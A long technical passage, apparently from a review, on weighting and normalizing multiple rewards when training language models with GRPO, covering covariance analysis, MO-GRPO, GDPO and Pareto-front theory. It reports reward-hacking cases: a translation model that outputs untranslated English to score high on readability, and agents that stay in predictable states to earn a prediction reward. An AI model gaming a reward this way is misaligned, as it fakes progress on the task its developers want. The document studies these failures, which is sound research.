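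Lu and Jiang attribute the missed declines to the law being local, since it describes the effect of one small update and not the combined effect of hundreds. Averaging the covariance over a whole run can also hide a stretch in which it was negative. Overfitting is another possible cause. The covariances were measured on training prompts and the declines on test problems, and on MATH-500 the model went through the same 300 training problems more than 30 times. Its accuracy on those problems could have kept rising while its accuracy on new ones fell.

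The size of the covariance was more informative than its sign. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, test accuracy rose from 0.08 to 0.90 in the first 35 steps and then levelled off. Accuracy's covariance averaged 0.057 during the rise and 0.009 afterwards. A small positive covariance means slow progress that noise can easily reverse, so COVER, the weight controller Lu and Jiang propose, adjusts the weights before the covariance turns negative.

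### Why the same training hurts some models and not others

The covariance law also doesn't explain why the same procedure affects models differently. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, most of the methods Lu and Jiang compared improved all three objectives, although accuracy with the plain weighted sum fell 0.20 from its peak. Larger models differed too. With dynamic weights, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 0.67 to 0.51 for Qwen2.5-7B-Base but rose from 0.31 to 0.80 for Qwen3-8B-Base.

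Their second explanation concerns the shape of the function that training climbs. Let $V$ be the model's average total on a prompt and $V^*$ the highest average it could reach. The function satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition if, for some positive $\mu$,

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\nabla V\|^2 \ \geq\ \mu\,(V^* - V)$$

Under this condition the gradient can vanish only where $V$ has reached its maximum, so training can't come to rest at a mediocre solution. Without it, training may stall at a point where the model does well on the easy objectives and poorly on the hard ones. Lu and Jiang derive the formula

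$$\mu = \frac{1}{2B}\left(\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}\, s^*\gamma - 2B\sigma_{max}\right), \qquad \gamma \approx \epsilon\,\sigma_{min}\sqrt{cL}$$

Here $p^*$ is the probability the model gives to the best answer, $s^*$ is that answer's total, $L$ is its length in tokens and $B$ is a bound on the size of any total. The quantities $\sigma_{max}$ and $\sigma_{min}$ measure how strongly and how weakly the model's token scores can respond to a change in its parameters. The formula rests on three assumptions:

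- Totals are bounded, and one answer is better than all others by a clear margin.
- Until the model reaches the optimum, no token has a probability above $1-\epsilon$.
- The gradients from the different tokens of an answer point in broadly the same direction, with a cosine of at least $c > 0$ between any two.

On this account, a model is at risk if it rarely gives the best answer, if even the best answer has a low total, or if the gradients from different tokens cancel out. Lu and Jiang call the assumption about token gradients strong and model-dependent. They didn't measure it because that would take too much compute for large models, and they regard the theorem mainly as an explanatory framework. A positive $\mu$ alone wouldn't protect accuracy, because $V$ can rise while one of its components falls.

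Another problem is that, under its own assumptions, the formula never gives a positive $\mu$ before training reaches the optimum. If no token has a probability above $1-\epsilon$, the best answer has a probability of at most $(1-\epsilon)^L$, and its odds are at most $1/(\epsilon L)$. The positive term in the brackets is then at most about $s^*\sigma_{min}\sqrt{c/L}$, which is always smaller than $2B\sigma_{max}$ because $s^* \le B$ and $\sigma_{min} \le \sigma_{max}$. The formula may still point to properties that matter, but it doesn't prove that training converges on one model and stalls on another.

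Answer length is a simpler clue. At the end of training, Qwen3-8B-Base still wrote about 650 tokens per answer, while the four other models of similar size that Lu and Jiang tested wrote about 100. All four lost accuracy from their peak, though one lost only a little. This doesn't explain why Qwen3 kept writing longer answers.

### Objectives that improve at different speeds

An objective can also lose out because the model learns it more slowly. If a reward is 0 or 1 and the model earns it on a fraction $p$ of its answers, the reward's variance is $p(1-p)$. When the rewards are uncorrelated, the covariance law reduces to this variance term, and each objective gains $\eta\, w\, p(1-p)$ per update. A model that is correct 2% of the time and clear 50% of the time has a variance of 0.0196 for accuracy and 0.25 for clarity. With equal weights, clarity improves almost 13 times as fast.

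A difference in speed only delays accuracy. For accuracy to fall, something must link it to the faster objective. In the four-answer example the link is in the rewards, because the clear answers are wrong. The link can also lie in the parameters that both objectives share, as Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, showed with a very small learning problem. An agent faces two situations and has two actions. Action 1 is right in situation 1, and action 2 is right in situation 2. One parameter affects both situations, and raising it makes action 1 more likely in each of them. Let $J_1$ and $J_2$ be the probabilities of acting correctly in each situation, and let $v_1 = J_1(1-J_1)$ and $v_2 = J_2(1-J_2)$ be the variances of the two rewards. Training on the sum of $J_1$ and $J_2$ then changes $J_1$ at the rate

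$$\dot{J}_1 = 2v_1^2 - v_1 v_2$$

The positive term is the agent's progress in situation 1, and the negative term is what it loses there when learning about situation 2 changes the shared parameter. If $J_1$ starts at 0.1 and $J_2$ at 0.5, their initial rates of change are −0.006 and +0.10, so the weaker skill declines while the stronger one improves. $J_1$ falls to about 0.08 and starts to recover only after $J_2$ passes 0.8. The task does not require this trade-off, because the agent can learn to act correctly in both situations.

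Schaul and colleagues call a region winner-take-all if one component improves there while all the others stall or decline. In their example, more than half of the low-performance starting points lie in such a region. Recovery is also slow, because an agent that rarely acts correctly rarely earns the reward it needs to learn from. The slow stretches disappeared when they trained the agent directly on the correct actions, as in supervised learning.

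Language models probably share the slow start, since they also learn from answers they sample themselves. They are less certain to share the winner-take-all regions, which require gradients that point in opposing directions. Lu and Jiang found that the gradients for accuracy, clarity and conciseness mostly did not oppose each other. The components in the small problem are also separate situations, whereas a language model gets several rewards for the same answer.

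Liu and colleagues saw a temporary loss of this kind in a language model, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They trained it on competition mathematics, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The model earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 of the 500 steps, and its correctness dropped over the same period. Correctness then recovered, more fully under GDPO than under GRPO. The covariance law may explain the recovery. Once every answer to a prompt is within the limit, the length reward no longer varies and its covariance with accuracy is zero, so only the accuracy reward still affects the update. The conciseness reward on MATH-500 had no fixed limit, which may be why accuracy didn't recover there. However, *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that an almost perfected objective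 can keep much of its influence as long as its reward still varies within rollout groups.

Giving the easier objective less weight had little effect. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter version with the weight on correctness fixed at 1 and lowered the weight on length. Reducing it to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of over-long answers on AIME, the invitational mathematics examination, by at most 1.3 percentage points. The share clearly rose only when the weight fell to 0.25. A smaller weight may slow the model's progress towards the length limit, but the model still reaches an easy limit long before training ends.

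## What a fixed weight controls: scale, spread and normalization

Changing a weight can have little effect partly because the weight is only one of two factors in an objective's influence. The other is the spread of its reward, meaning the standard deviation among the answers in a rollout group. GRPO subtracts the group's average, so only differences between answers count. If $\sigma_i$ is the spread of reward $i$, $z_i$ is the number of spreads by which an answer beats the group's average on that reward, and $\sigma_s$ is the spread of the weighted sum, then the GRPO advantage is

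$$A = \sum_i \frac{w_i\,\sigma_i}{\sigma_s}\, z_i$$

All objectives share the same $\sigma_s$, so the effective weight of an objective is $w_i\sigma_i$, its stated weight times its spread. Suppose clarity has a spread of 0.30 and accuracy 0.10. With equal stated weights, clarity has three times the effective weight of accuracy. A developer who wants accuracy to count twice as much as clarity needs to give it six times the stated weight.

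Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, express the same point as a correlation between each reward and the advantage. For equal weights and a large group it is

$$\text{Corr}(r_i, A) = \frac{\sigma_i^2 + \sum_{j \neq i}\text{Cov}(r_i, r_j)}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_s}$$

The numerator is the covariance between the reward and the total, so its sign determines whether a small update improves the objective, as in Lu and Jiang's covariance law. If the two rewards in the example are uncorrelated, the advantage has a correlation of 0.95 with clarity and 0.32 with accuracy. If the rewards have a correlation of −0.5, the advantage's correlation with accuracy falls to −0.19, and training makes accurate answers rarer even though the stated weights are equal.

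A reward's spread depends on the grader's units, so scoring clarity from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1 multiplies its effective weight by ten. Spread also changes as the model learns. A 0-or-1 accuracy reward varies most when half the answers are correct, so the effect of a fixed weight can grow early in training and shrink as accuracy nears 100%.

### Prompts on which only one reward varies

On a hard prompt, every answer in the group may be wrong. The accuracy scores are then all the same, and the total reward varies only with clarity. Dividing by the total's standard deviation cancels the weight on clarity. If all four answers about the coat were wrong, with clarity scores of 0.2, 0.6, 1.0 and 0.2, their advantages would be −0.90, +0.30, +1.51 and −0.90 whether the weight on clarity was 0.7 or 0.01.

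*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) tested this cancellation with language-model agents in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. The agents received 10 points for finishing a task and a small extra reward when their predictions of the next observation improved. Wang set the coefficient on the prediction reward to 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. The largest advantages were between 7 and 9 in all three runs, with no trend, and the success rate ended at 1% or lower each time. The agents had learned to stay in situations they could predict. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, the success rate returned to its level without the prediction reward.

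The cancellation applies to any group in which one reward varies, but the collapse may not carry over to single answers. Wang's training program pooled up to 200 steps in each comparison, which allows advantages of up to about 14, whereas comparing four answers limits them to 1.73.

### Normalizing each reward before adding

MO-GRPO and GDPO both reverse the order of operations. They standardize each reward within the rollout group and only then add:

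$$A = \sum_i w_i\, z_i, \qquad z_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_i)}{\text{std}(r_i)}$$

MO-GRPO uses equal weights. GDPO allows unequal weights and adds a second step, which subtracts the average advantage across the whole batch of prompts and divides the result by the batch's standard deviation. This step keeps advantages from growing as developers add rewards. Liu and colleagues found that training sometimes failed to converge without it.

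Standardizing each reward before weighting it makes the grader's units irrelevant, since multiplying a reward by ten also multiplies its standard deviation by ten. It also preserves the weight on hard prompts where only clarity varies. The standardized clarity reward is still multiplied by 0.01 or 0.7, so a small weight keeps such a prompt's influence small compared with that of prompts where accuracy varies.

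Liu and colleagues use groups of two answers, scored on two 0-or-1 rewards, to show what GRPO loses. In one group the totals are 0 and 1 because the second answer earns one reward. In another they are 0 and 2 because it earns both. GRPO gives both groups advantages of −0.71 and +0.71. Before the batch step, GDPO gives the first group the same advantages but gives the second −1.41 and +1.41. Both methods favour the second answer in each group, but GDPO produces a larger update for the prompt where that answer earns both rewards.

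The second illustration from Liu and colleagues, in a summary for the ICML conference, is less convincing. In it, an accurate but verbose answer and a brief but wrong one receive identical scores under GRPO. If the group contains only those two answers and the weights are equal, GDPO gives them identical scores too, because the two standardized rewards cancel. GDPO also gives identical scores in the paper's three-answer example, where the first two answers earn one reward and the third earns the other. In larger groups the two rewards often have different spreads, and GDPO then gives a higher score to the answer that earns the reward with the smaller spread.

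The reward with the larger spread isn't always the more important one. In the coat example, accuracy has a spread of 0.50 and clarity 0.33, so GRPO with equal weights gives accuracy more influence. Normalizing each reward separately makes their influence equal. If we rescale the results to the same overall size, the dense but correct answer A drops from +0.39 to +0.08, while the clear but wrong answer C rises from 0.00 to +0.43. Equal influence is also a choice about priorities, so a developer who cares more about accuracy must still give it a larger weight.

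Normalizing each reward separately does not remove interference between rewards either. When two equally weighted rewards have a correlation of $\rho$, each has a correlation of $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}$ with the advantage, which is never negative. With three rewards, this correlation can be negative. In the earlier example with one long, correct answer and three short, wrong ones, accuracy has a correlation of −0.58 with clarity and −1 with conciseness. These sum to −1.58, which outweighs accuracy's own contribution of 1, so the next update still lowers accuracy.

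*CorrGRPO* (2026) changes the denominator instead. In its worked example, one of three rewards accounts for about 91% of the variance of the total and so determines how strongly GRPO shrinks the advantages. *CorrGRPO* computes the denominator from correlations, which don't depend on units, but keeps the total the same. The denominator applies equally to every reward in the group, so this changes how much each prompt counts but not the balance between clarity and accuracy on that prompt.

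### The cost of enlarging small differences

Suppose four answers are about equally clear, and an imprecise grader gives them 0.90, 0.91, 0.90 and 0.91. Standardizing turns these scores into −1, +1, −1 and +1, the same values it would give the accuracy scores of two wrong and two correct answers. Under GRPO with equal weights, the clarity scores would have 1% of the influence of accuracy. Under separate normalization they have the same influence, although the differences in clarity scores may be pure noise.

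*RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that in GRPO with a single reward, the minimum noise in a prompt's update is inversely proportional to the reward's variance, so halving the standard deviation quadruples that minimum. Separate normalization applies GRPO's division by the standard deviation to every reward, including those that hardly vary. Ichihara and colleagues' code adds 0.0001 to each standard deviation, which prevents division by zero but barely changes a standard deviation of 0.005. Scoring clarity on a coarser scale would help more, because answers the grader can't reliably tell apart would get the same score and an advantage of zero.

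Standardizing within groups also leaves differences between prompts. Wang and colleagues show in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* that the mean square of a standardized reward over a batch equals the share of rollout groups in which the reward varies. If accuracy varies within groups on a fifth of the prompts and clarity on four fifths, clarity's mean square is four times as large, even with equal weights.

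### Readable translations against accurate ones

Ichihara and colleagues' main experiment directly tests readability against accuracy in translation. They trained three models of about 3 billion parameters to translate English into Japanese, and two of the three to translate it into Chinese. The accuracy reward came from BLEURT, a learned metric that compares a translation with a reference. The readability reward came from jReadability for Japanese and TRank for Chinese. They trained on data from the 2021 to 2023 WMT translation competitions and tested on data from the 2024 competition.

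The readability scores vary much more than the BLEURT scores. Across the 2024 texts, the standard deviation of jReadability was 2.2 to 3.4 times that of BLEURT, depending on the model and the type of text. For literary, social-media and spoken texts in Chinese, the standard deviation of TRank was 11 to 24 times that of BLEURT. These figures include differences between source texts, so they are only a rough guide to the spread within rollout groups.

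The table gives accuracy and readability for each model. A higher jReadability score or a lower TRank score means easier text. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o-mini, the judge, chose the trained model's output over the starting model's.

| Language and model | Start | GRPO | MO-GRPO | Win rate, GRPO | Win rate, MO-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese, Sarashina | 0.66 / 0.70 | 0.62 / 0.86 | 0.69 / 0.76 | 66.0% | 76.8% |
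| Japanese, Qwen | 0.67 / 0.66 | 0.65 / 0.74 | 0.67 / 0.67 | 53.0% | 88.8% |
| Japanese, Llama | 0.65 / 0.67 | 0.60 / 0.90 | 0.66 / 0.69 | 35.6% | 68.8% |
| Chinese, Qwen | 0.73 / −2.73 | 0.71 / −3.20 | 0.73 / −2.85 | 53.9% | 68.1% |
| Chinese, Llama | 0.69 / −2.44 | 0.62 / −2.98 | 0.71 / −2.55 | 33.2% | 71.7% |

Training with GRPO made every model's output more readable but less accurate. MO-GRPO kept or improved accuracy in all five cases, with smaller gains in readability. With Sarashina, its accuracy was 0.69, close to the 0.70 reached by training with GRPO on BLEURT alone. Larger rollout groups made GRPO's imbalance worse. As the group grew from two answers to six, Sarashina's readability under GRPO rose from 0.77 to 0.87 and its accuracy fell from 0.67 to 0.64, while both scores stayed nearly constant under MO-GRPO.

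Much of GRPO's failure with Llama came from a flaw in the readability reward, which let the model score well without translating. One output that should have been in Japanese was a simple English sentence with a readability score of 0.99. On the Chinese test, 68.7% of outputs after GRPO were not in Chinese, compared with 14.7% before training and 5.6% after MO-GRPO. When Ichihara and colleagues added a large penalty for output in the wrong language, GRPO's share of such outputs fell to 1.2%. Its win rate rose from 33.2% to 71.5%, compared with 74.0% for MO-GRPO, which reduced the gap between the two methods from 38.5 points to 2.5.

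Another comparison suggests that developers can get most of the benefit with fixed weights. Ichihara and colleagues measured each reward's mean and standard deviation once, on the 2021 data, and normalized with those numbers throughout training. Dividing a reward by a constant standard deviation is the same as giving it a fixed weight. This version also avoided the readability exploit and did only slightly worse than MO-GRPO. They conclude that a reasonable scale is what matters, though they warn that the right constants differ between types of text.

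GPT-4o-mini was the only judge of overall quality, and no people rated the translations. Some of its verdicts are hard to explain. It picked the Japanese Qwen model in 88.8% of comparisons, although neither of that model's scores had moved by more than 0.01. The results also depended on the model. In a repeat of the Japanese test with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, GRPO raised readability from 0.66 to 0.69 with no loss of accuracy.

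When rewards strongly oppose each other, giving them equal influence can also leave the model learning almost nothing. On general instructions, Ichihara and colleagues combined a preference model that favours long answers with a reward for matching the length of a reference answer. GRPO raised the Qwen model's preference score from 5.55 to 5.81 and lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.36. MO-GRPO ended at 5.51 and 0.44, both close to the starting scores. Ichihara and colleagues regard this as the right outcome because both rewards matter, but a developer could have had nearly the same model without training.

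### Tool calling and mathematics with a length limit

Liu and colleagues compared GDPO with GRPO on tool calling, where a model must choose a software function and fill in its parameters. One reward scored the correctness of the call from −3 to 3, and another was 1 if the output had the required format and 0 if it did not. They trained two Qwen2.5 models five times with each method and tested them on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reached an average accuracy of 32.8% and a correct format in 80.7% of cases with GDPO, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% with GRPO. The 3-billion-parameter model gained less from GDPO, with improvements of 1.7 points in accuracy and 0.6 points in correct format.

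They also ran GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. The smaller model reached 29.3% accuracy but never produced the correct format. The same change had fixed the problem with Wang's agents. The results probably differ because, on prompts where all answers are equally correct or incorrect, the division enlarges whatever small reward still varies. In ALFWorld that was a reward the agents could exploit, while in tool calling it was the format reward that developers wanted the model to learn. Removing the division also leaves the balance within each group unchanged, so it can't replace separate normalization.

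*Two is better than one* (2026) tests more directly whether rewards should be normalized before or after they are added, training Qwen2.5-1.5B on two reward signals with the same prompts, random seeds and optimizer. Accuracy stayed at its peak when the rewards were normalized separately, but peaked early and drifted down when they were added first. The paper attributes this decline to the signal with the larger variance dominating the total.

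Liu and colleagues trained three models on mathematics with the 4,000-token limit and tested each on five benchmarks. GDPO produced fewer over-long answers than GRPO in all 15 comparisons. It was more accurate in ten, less accurate in four and equally accurate in one. The largest difference in accuracy was on AIME with the 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, where GDPO scored 29.4% and GRPO 23.1%. For the two larger models, the differences on AIME were 2.9 and 2.3 points, or about one problem in a set of 30. All three models had been more accurate on AIME before training with either method, so GDPO reduced the loss of accuracy that came with shorter answers but didn't eliminate it.

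The formula helps explain why GDPO enforces the length limit more strictly. Suppose one answer in a group of 16 is too long and half the answers are correct. With equal weights, GRPO penalizes that answer 1.9 times as much for being too long as for being wrong. GDPO penalizes it 3.9 times as much, because standardizing the length reward turns a failure by only one answer into a large deviation.

### Lowering the weight on length

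The table shows the AIME results from Liu and colleagues' weight sweep on the 7-billion-parameter model. The weight on correctness stayed at 1 throughout the sweep. Before training, the model scored 55.4% and exceeded the limit in 85.6% of its answers.

| Weight on length | GRPO: accuracy | GRPO: too long | GDPO: accuracy | GDPO: too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50.2% | 2.1% | 53.1% | 0.2% |
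| 0.75 | 51.2% | 2.5% | 54.4% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 52.1% | 2.3% | 53.8% | 0.8% |
| 0.25 | 53.3% | 4.9% | 54.7% | 3.9% |

Even at a weight of 0.25, over-long answers were far rarer than before training. Differences in spread can't fully explain this weak response to the weight, since GDPO removes them and responded just as weakly. This fits the earlier explanation that the limit is easy to reach. Accuracy under GRPO did rise steadily as the weight fell, by 3.1 points in total, so lowering the weight had some effect. When Liu and colleagues gave the length reward only for correct answers, the share of over-long answers followed the weight more closely.

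### Setting weights by hand

In Hugging Face's TRL, a widely used training library, the graders' scores determine the effective weights unless developers intervene. According to the *GRPO Trainer* documentation, the library gives every reward a default weight of 1.0 and adds the rewards before normalizing. Developers can switch to GDPO's order with the "normalize_then_sum" option. The library also records each reward's mean and standard deviation during training.

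With the default order, a developer can set the weights by choosing a ratio of influence and dividing each side by that reward's typical spread within a rollout group. If the spreads are 0.10 for accuracy and 0.30 for clarity, giving accuracy twice the influence of clarity requires weights of about 0.86 and 0.14. A standard deviation calculated over a whole batch is a poor substitute because it includes differences between prompts that GRPO subtracts. The developer needs to recalculate the weights after changing the grader or the type of prompt, and once the model has improved enough for the spreads to shift.

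Separate normalization makes this correction unnecessary, but it changes the effect of weights tuned under the default order. Weights of 0.86 and 0.14, which gave a ratio of two to one under that order, would now give six to one.

A search over weights should take large steps, such as 1, 0.25 and 0.06 rather than 1, 0.9 and 0.8. The length experiment would have seemed to show that weights don't matter if it had stopped at 0.5. If even large steps change nothing, the model may have little room left to improve on those rewards. *SAW* (2026) found that GDPO reached similar levels on tool calling with and without dynamic weights, because the model had already earned most of both rewards. When one objective rises while outputs get visibly worse, as when Llama stopped translating, fixing that reward is likely to help more than changing the weights.

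## Which trade-offs a weighted sum can and cannot reach

Even if a developer corrects for the spread of the rewards, so that each weight has its intended influence, some trade-offs between accuracy and clarity may stay out of reach. Lu and colleagues give this as a reason to change the weights during training, arguing that fixed weights provably miss the non-convex parts of a Pareto front, which bend inwards. The theorem behind this claim is correct, but it matters only if the front has such parts. The front has none if developers judge a model by its average rewards and the model can represent any policy, but it can have them if developers judge the model by single answers.

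### A middle answer that no weights select

Suppose a new prompt has three possible answers. Answer A is correct but unreadable, with an accuracy of 1 and a clarity of 0. Answer B is easy to read but wrong, with an accuracy of 0 and a clarity of 1. Answer C scores 0.4 on both. Neither A nor B dominates C, because C is clearer than A and more accurate than B.

If accuracy has weight $w$ and clarity $1-w$, the totals are $w$ for A, $1-w$ for B and 0.4 for C. For any $w$, at least one of A and B scores 0.5 or more, so no weights put C first.

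On a plot of accuracy against clarity, all points with the same weighted total lie on a straight line, and the weights set its slope. Maximizing the total means sliding this line outwards to the last attainable point it touches. C lies behind the line that joins A and B, so the sliding line always reaches C before it reaches at least one of them, and C is never the optimum.

This can't happen if the attainable set is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. By the supporting hyperplane theorem, every point on the edge of a convex set has a line through it with the set entirely on one side. With three or more objectives, the line becomes a plane or hyperplane. For a Pareto-optimal point, the slope of that line gives weights under which no other point scores higher.

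### Random answers fill the gap

A language model doesn't have to pick one answer per prompt. It gives each answer a probability, and its average reward on objective $m$ is

$$J_m(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r_m(x,y)$$

A policy's average reward is linear in its probabilities. If one policy averages (1, 0) and another (0, 1), a policy that mixes their probabilities equally averages (0.5, 0.5). Other mixtures have averages on the straight line between (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the average rewards of all random policies form a convex set. Averaging over many prompts keeps the set convex. A coin-flip between A and B beats C on both objectives, so always giving C isn't Pareto-optimal when only averages count.

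The same result holds in multi-step reinforcement learning. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Herman and Yu, 2023) proves that the set of attainable average returns is convex when policies can randomize their actions in each state, and concludes that weighted sums are not the bottleneck. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that in tasks of fixed length, every Pareto-optimal randomized policy maximizes some weighted sum with all weights positive. It also shows that this can fail for deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state.

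Lu and colleagues cite two surveys for their claim, but both support the more limited version. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) says that the policies weighted sums find are enough whenever stochastic policies are allowed. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) adds that this holds even for users with non-linear preferences, as long as more of each objective is never worse. Mixing these policies produces the rest of the front.

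Lu and colleagues also argue that the mapping from a model's parameters to its average rewards is highly non-linear and non-convex. It is, but that doesn't make the set of attainable average rewards non-convex. Suppose answer A earns rewards (1, 0), answer B earns (0, 1), and a single parameter $\theta$ sets the probability of A to $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, with the model otherwise giving B. The mapping is curved, but the average rewards still lie on the straight line between (1, 0) and (0, 1).

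Finding the right weights is harder than proving that they exist. In the three-answer example, A is the only optimum when the weight on accuracy is above 0.5, and B is the only optimum when it is below 0.5. At exactly 0.5, every mixture of A and B ties, so the weights don't determine which one training produces. Lu, Herman and Yu argue that weighted sums do badly in practice both for this reason and because most reinforcement learning algorithms favour deterministic policies.

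They fix this by adding a strongly concave function of the action probabilities to the reward, which leaves a single best mixture for each set of weights. In fine-tuning, the KL penalty has the same effect. Suppose the weights are equal, the starting model gives all three answers equally often, and the penalty strength $\beta$ is 0.1. The optimum then gives A and B about 42% each and C about 16%. Raising the weight on accuracy to 0.55 changes these shares to 63%, 23% and 14%, so a small change in the weights now produces a moderate change in the mixture. However, the penalty also keeps some probability on C, which lowers the average rewards under equal weights to 0.48 each, slightly below the 0.50 from a coin flip between A and B.

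### Models with too few parameters

The convexity argument assumes that the model can represent any mixture of answers, but a model with limited parameters may not be able to. Suppose each answer has two sentences, and a very limited model independently makes each sentence precise with probability $p$ and simple otherwise. The accuracy reward is 1 only if both sentences are precise, and the clarity reward is 1 only if both are simple.

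The averages are then $p^2$ for accuracy and $(1-p)^2$ for clarity. At $p = 0.5$ both are 0.25, and no other value of $p$ improves one without lowering the other. But the weighted sum $wp^2 + (1-w)(1-p)^2$ curves upwards, so its maximum is always at $p = 0$ or $p = 1$, and fixed weights can't reach any trade-off in between. A model whose second sentence depended on its first could write both precisely half the time and both simply the other half, averaging 0.5 on each objective. Language models do take their earlier words into account, but a finite model still can't fit every mixture on every prompt.

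*Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) studies this limit in a linear network with one shared layer of $q$ units, which feeds a separate output for each of $k$ prediction tasks. If $q$ is at least $k$, the network can reach the lowest possible error on every task at once, and any positive task weights lead to that solution. If $q$ is smaller, the tasks compete for the shared units.

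Hu and colleagues analysed the cases $q = 1$ and $q = k-1$. The attainable results lie on up to $2^{k-1}$ curved surfaces, and a balanced Pareto-optimal solution can lie in a valley where several of them meet. Moving from there along one of the surfaces always improves the weighted sum, whatever the weights, so optimising it never ends at that solution. In their experiment with three tasks, 100,000 random sets of weights left much of the centre of the Pareto front empty.

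For $q = 1$, they give a condition under which weighted sums reach the whole front. It must be possible to reverse the signs of some tasks' best predictions so that no two tasks are negatively correlated. The probability that randomly drawn tasks meet this condition falls very quickly as the number of tasks grows. Two tasks always meet it, because reversing one removes any negative correlation. In this model, then, weighted sums can reach every optimal trade-off between two objectives such as accuracy and clarity, but they might miss some if conciseness is added.

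The result applies only loosely to language models. The network that Hu and colleagues studied makes fixed predictions and trains on squared errors, while a language model samples its answers. They say it is unclear whether their results extend to non-linear networks. They also show that choosing at random between two trained networks makes the attainable set convex again. A developer could do the same by sending some prompts to an accuracy-focused model and the rest to a clarity-focused one, but neither model would give a user a balanced answer.

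### Training that stops short

The theorems describe the best policy for given weights, but training may not find it. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) separates the question of whether suitable weights exist for a policy from whether an efficient algorithm can find that policy. If the starting model gives answer B once in 1,000 attempts, only 1.6% of rollout groups of 16 contain it, even though the best policy may give B half the time. Lu and Jiang suggest that training can stall at solutions that favour the easier objectives, which would also keep it from reaching the best policy.

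Some methods therefore aim for a weaker target than the true Pareto front. Hairi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, look for Pareto-stationary policies, which no small change can improve on every objective at once. Such policies may still be far from that front.

When a model trained with fixed weights fails to reach a balanced result, developers can't tell from that alone whether the weighted sum or the training caused the failure. A longer run, a larger model or a different starting model might reach the result with the same weights.

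### One reader gets one answer

Choosing between A and B by coin flip gives an average reward of 0.5 on both objectives, but each reader gets an answer that is either unreadable or wrong. If an answer is useful only when both rewards are at least 0.3, C is the only useful answer of the three. A reader who gets a single answer may reasonably prefer C, even though it scores below 0.5 on both objectives.

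The difference is whether we average the rewards before or after scoring them. Suppose the score is the lower of the two rewards. If we average first, the coin-flip has rewards of 0.5 and 0.5, so it scores 0.5 and beats C's 0.4. If we score each answer first, A and B both get 0, so the coin-flip averages 0 and C wins. The order makes no difference for a weighted sum, because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2023) studies the version that scores each outcome before averaging, known as the expected scalarized return.

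Many evaluations report only average accuracy and average clarity, so they can't distinguish a model that gives balanced answers from one that alternates between extremes. Reporting the share of answers that meet a minimum score on both would show the difference.

Deterministic decoding also rules out the coin-flip, because the model always gives the same answer to a prompt. The only options on that prompt are then A, B and C, and the claim that weighted sums miss a Pareto-optimal choice is correct. Averages over many prompts are less affected. For example, a deterministic model that answers 500 of 1,000 similar prompts with A and the rest with B still averages 0.5 on both objectives.

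### Why changing the weights doesn't select C

Lu and colleagues expect dynamic weights to reach trade-offs that fixed weights can't. In the three-answer example they don't, at least under the exponential tilt behind the covariance law. If the weights change at every step, the probabilities after $T$ steps are

$$p_T(y) \propto p_0(y)\, \exp\Big(\eta \sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t(y)\Big) = p_0(y)\, e^{\eta T \bar{s}(y)}$$

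Here $\bar{s}(y)$ is the answer's total under the average of all the weights used. The schedule therefore has the same effect as fixed weights set to that average. For example, spending half of training with a weight of 0.9 on accuracy and half with 0.1 has the same result as using equal weights throughout. Under any schedule, C's average total is 0.4 and at least one of A and B has an average total of 0.5 or more, so C becomes rarer relative to that answer.

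With a KL penalty towards a fixed reference model, earlier weights don't affect the optimum. Once the weights settle at equal values, the best policy in the example gives C a probability of 16%, even if an earlier stage of training made C more common. Lu and colleagues' hypervolume method doesn't favour C either. Its factor, between 0.5 and 2, is the same for every answer in a training step, so it doesn't change their ranking.

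The result of real training can depend on the order in which the weights are applied, because answers share parameters and the model learns only from the answers it samples. A developer might also stop at a checkpoint where C is common. But C is still not optimal for the final weights, and enough further training would make it rarer. Dynamic weights may help a model learn faster or avoid a stall, but that is different from reaching a part of the front that no fixed weights could select.

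Ranking C first requires weights that depend on the answer. Taking the minimum of the two rewards does this by giving all the weight to whichever reward is lower for that answer, so the score is no longer a weighted sum with fixed weights.

### Scoring rules that favour balanced answers

The table compares several rules for scoring each answer. The last column shows how often the best policy gives C, with a uniform starting model and $\beta = 0.1$ as before. Where a rule uses weights, they are 0.5 each.

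| Scoring rule | Score of A and of B | Score of C | Share of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.50 | 0.40 | 16% |
| Minimum | 0.00 | 0.40 | 96% |
| Tchebycheff | −0.50 | −0.30 | 79% |
| Smooth Tchebycheff, $\mu = 0.1$ | −0.50 | −0.37 | 65% |
| Weighted sum of square roots | 0.50 | 0.63 | 65% |
| Weighted sum of log-sigmoids | −1.52 | −0.31 | over 99% |

These shares don't rank the rules, because they also depend on how large each rule's scores are compared with $\beta$.

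The simplest rule is to take the minimum of the rewards. In a GRPO group that contains one of each answer, this gives C an advantage of +1.41 and the other two −0.71. Equal weights reverse these signs. But the minimum ignores any gain in the higher reward, so an answer with rewards of 0.4 and 1.0 ties with C. It also requires comparable scales, since it treats 0.4 for accuracy and 0.4 for clarity as equally bad.

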